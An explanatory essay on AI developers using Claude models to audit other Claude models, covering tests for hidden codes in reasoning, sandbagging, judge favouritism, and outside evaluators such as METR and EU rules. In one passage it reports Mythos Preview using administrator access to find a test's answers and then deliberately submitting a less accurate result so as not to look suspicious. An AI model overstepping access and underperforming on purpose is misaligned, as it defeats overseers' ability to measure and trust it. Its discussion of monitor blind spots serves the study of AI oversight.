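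The rewording test also had an outside measure, which was how well the model did at maths. The researchers were checking whether the model hid information in the wording or punctuation of its reasoning. They trained one version of the model on the original reasoning from 9,000 maths transcripts and another on Sonnet 4's rewording of it. Both versions did about equally well at maths, so whatever the rewording removed wasn't contributing much. The test would have missed any code that survived the rewording, though.

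The search for deliberate underperformance relied more heavily on Claude. A model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities to avoid stricter safeguards. Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript out of 10 for signs of this and for anything else concerning. A researcher then read all 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above 1 for underperformance or above 3 for concern. In one, Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find a test's answers. It then reasoned that a near-perfect result would look suspicious and submitted a less accurate one.

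Having Sonnet 4.6 choose which transcripts a person reads is a sensible way to save time. If a transcript takes 20 minutes to read, one person would need about eight weeks to read 1,000 but less than a day to read 20. The low thresholds also help, because a slight suspicion is enough to bring in a person. But reading the flagged cases can reveal only Sonnet 4.6's false alarms, not what it missed in the other 980 or so. If the researcher had also read 300 of those at random and found nothing, Anthropic could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% contained underperformance that a person would recognise. Mythos Preview also made Sonnet 4.6's task easier by discussing its plan openly in its reasoning, which future models may not do.

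### What the label test can detect

Anthropic worried that a Claude judge might go easy on a model it recognised as Claude. To test this, researchers generated transcripts in which an AI agent sometimes did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Each judge scored out of 10 how safely the agent had behaved. The instructions named either Claude or another frontier model as the agent, and the researchers compared the scores under the two labels:

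| Judge | Favouritism towards transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially after a reminder that the judge was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |

The test did find favouritism in Haiku 4.5, so the small figures for the larger models are somewhat reassuring. They suggest that simply telling these judges they are grading Claude does little harm.

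However, explicit labels also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, even though the same models were much more lenient when their own patch appeared in their part of the conversation. A label test does not measure that leniency. It also does not measure bias that may arise because the judge recognises Claude's style without a label, or shares the misconception that led the other model to misbehave.

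Anthropic's design would not measure a general preference for Claude's style. A small Claude model, different from all the judges, produced every transcript so that no judge could recognise its own work. But if Claude judges overrate anything that sounds like Claude, they will add the same points under both labels, and those points will cancel out when the scores are compared. Suppose a transcript deserves a 3. A judge that gives it 6.1 with the Claude label and 6 with the other has a measured favouritism of 0.1 points, although it overrates the transcript by about three.

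A judge whose average favouritism is small can also make a few large errors. If it adds four points to 5% of transcripts and nothing to the rest, its average favouritism is only 0.2 points. Those 5% could be the transcripts with the serious misbehaviour that the audit is supposed to find.

A stronger test would plant the same misbehaviour in matching transcripts from the model under assessment and another developer's model. Researchers could then count the violations that Claude judges and judges from other model families missed in each set. If Claude judges missed more of Claude's violations than the other judges did, but no more of the other model's violations, the likely reason would be favouritism or a shared blind spot.

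### A 24-minute review

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the company's new Risk Report in August 2026. Anthropic let the model read internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes and began its review by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment.

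Some findings from such a review can be useful even though declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. If Claude points to a Slack message that contradicts the draft, a person can open the message and check, so it doesn't matter much whether the reviewer was biased. But when Claude reports that nothing important is missing, readers have to trust that it searched thoroughly and judged fairly, and 24 minutes of work by a related model is weak support for that. Still, an outsider with only the published report couldn't have compared it with the Slack messages.

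In the same report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". It kept the higher rating in its later card for Mythos 5.1, saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It is mildly encouraging that the company doesn't always publish the most favourable rating it thinks it could defend, although nothing indicates that Claude's review led it to raise the rating.

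### Circular evidence and short deadlines

The obvious objection is that the process is circular. If a Claude judge misses a fault, Anthropic may release a model with that fault and then use that model to judge the next one. Another Claude judge may well miss the same fault.

Short deadlines make this harder to fix. Before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review the model's alignment. This was an improvement, since it had never held such a review before. But people can't read many long transcripts in a day, so a developer that allows less time has to rely more on models.

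In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, thinks Anthropic's risk ratings ultimately depend on "vibes". The company collects a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat more capable than the last, and decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz considers most of these decisions good, but disagrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research.

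If Mowshowitz is right, a slightly lenient Claude judge may matter less than it seems, because no particular score would have forced Anthropic to decide differently. For the same reason, correcting the judge's bias wouldn't make the final decision much easier to check.

Developers still have good reasons to use models in this way. A model can apply the same instructions to thousands of transcripts, and it may detect a technical trick that a tired person would miss. People also remain involved. When Anthropic redacted parts of its February report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, it gave its internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees access to the redacted passages. These readers can catch errors that Claude models share, but they work for the company whose product they are reviewing.

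The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, argues that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supply expertise that a company lacks. How well they do this depends on what the third party can see and publish.

### What outside evaluators can see

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. It depends mainly on donations and doesn't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies' permission to test unreleased models.

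Independent auditors often get no more access than an ordinary customer, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. METR usually gets more, but its pre-release tests are still limited. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

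An outside evaluator's agreement is weaker evidence when the developer supplied most of the information. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the model's effect on the company's research is in line with current trends and that METR's findings are consistent with this. But METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran only a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's scores were misleading, METR's conclusion could be wrong for the same reason as Anthropic's.

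Outside tests may also omit the questions on which developers rely most on their own models. In September, METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research, but did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Other work covers some of this gap. In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, and the Mythos 5.2 card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

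METR's criticisms show that outside review can find real problems. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

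METR was less critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though it wanted more analysis in places.

### Who controls the final text?

For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR based the summary on observations it had made by September 23, almost seven weeks before publication. The terms for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were similar.

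Other agreements have given companies different powers over what evaluators publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. For a May 2026 report on the risks from AI agents inside companies, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which of their private evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

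A company with a right to edit may not use it to change anything important. Sato, a METR employee, explained that OpenAI's redactions to an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5, had affected neither its conclusions nor its tone. Sato considered company review reasonable for a public summary that METR did not intend as formal oversight. Still, a reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether an edit corrected a fact or softened a criticism. METR handled this well in its review of the February Risk Report by publishing both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

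From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

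Anthropic could remove private information from the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and how much is missing, but they must take much of the reasoning on trust. Investors similarly rely on an auditor who sees records they don't.

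The private evidence made a difference in at least one case. In April, Anthropic described its threshold for automated research as compressing two years of progress into one, or doubling the speed. In its public report in August, it stated that AI had made research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

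METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of a catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When an estimate falls just on the convenient side of a threshold, readers should ask whether someone adjusted it to land there, as they would with a profit just above zero. A single estimate or profit can't show that anyone did.

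### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum (Transluce, *Governance*).

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company that provides a system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. One item on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or one of its direct competitors. METR applied AEF-1 to its May 2026 report.

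The Forum asked for more in an open letter that September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside a company, and its main conditions are:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and no payment depends on their findings.
- Companies use several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
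- Companies have a limited time to redact findings before publication, and only to protect certain interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

Anthropic's right to edit METR's summaries is hard to reconcile with full editorial control, though METR approved the final wording. The summaries were also based on short pre-release tests, not the kind of work inside a company that the letter addresses.

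*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the Forum's members are independent. Many of them share funders, and some of their leaders used to work for AI companies. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This led to a second critique in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard has serious loopholes.

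The checklist asks only about current employment, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats authors' interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's own disclosures, that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. METR did not hide the talks, but the checklist's question about employment did not cover them.

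Asking about past jobs and current offers would easily close this loophole. But banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test these systems, because they probably learned by working on them. They could instead be allowed to contribute but not to decide the conclusions. Similarly, when heart specialists write clinical guidelines, panel members with relevant ties can join the discussion but can't vote.

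Another objection is that Section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its assessor but doesn't bar the company's rivals, which may gain from a harsh report. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the AI research company Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, would be one of its embedded assessors. The public announcements don't suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still held.

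Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't remove the influence of evaluators' hopes for future access. An evaluator that expects to need the company's permission again has a reason to be lenient, even without a job offer, a shareholding or a fee. Better disclosure wouldn't solve this, because every evaluator that depends on invitations has the same incentive. Someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator, as the regulator did in the Gujarat trial.

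The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

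### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Companies may do these evaluations themselves. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, they should also give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code describes that access only in general terms.

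The European Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act mentions access through a model's programming interface and through other technical means, including source code. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed a draft specifying that those other means include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Such a rule would let the Commission's evaluators examine a model in ways that an evaluator with a few days of ordinary access can't.

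Officials must also decide who counts as independent. The Commission's workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers both evaluators' independence and their qualifications.

No federal law in the United States requires an outside assessment before a company releases a model. A White House accord on AI addresses independent assessment, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it contains a "giant loophole". Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any.
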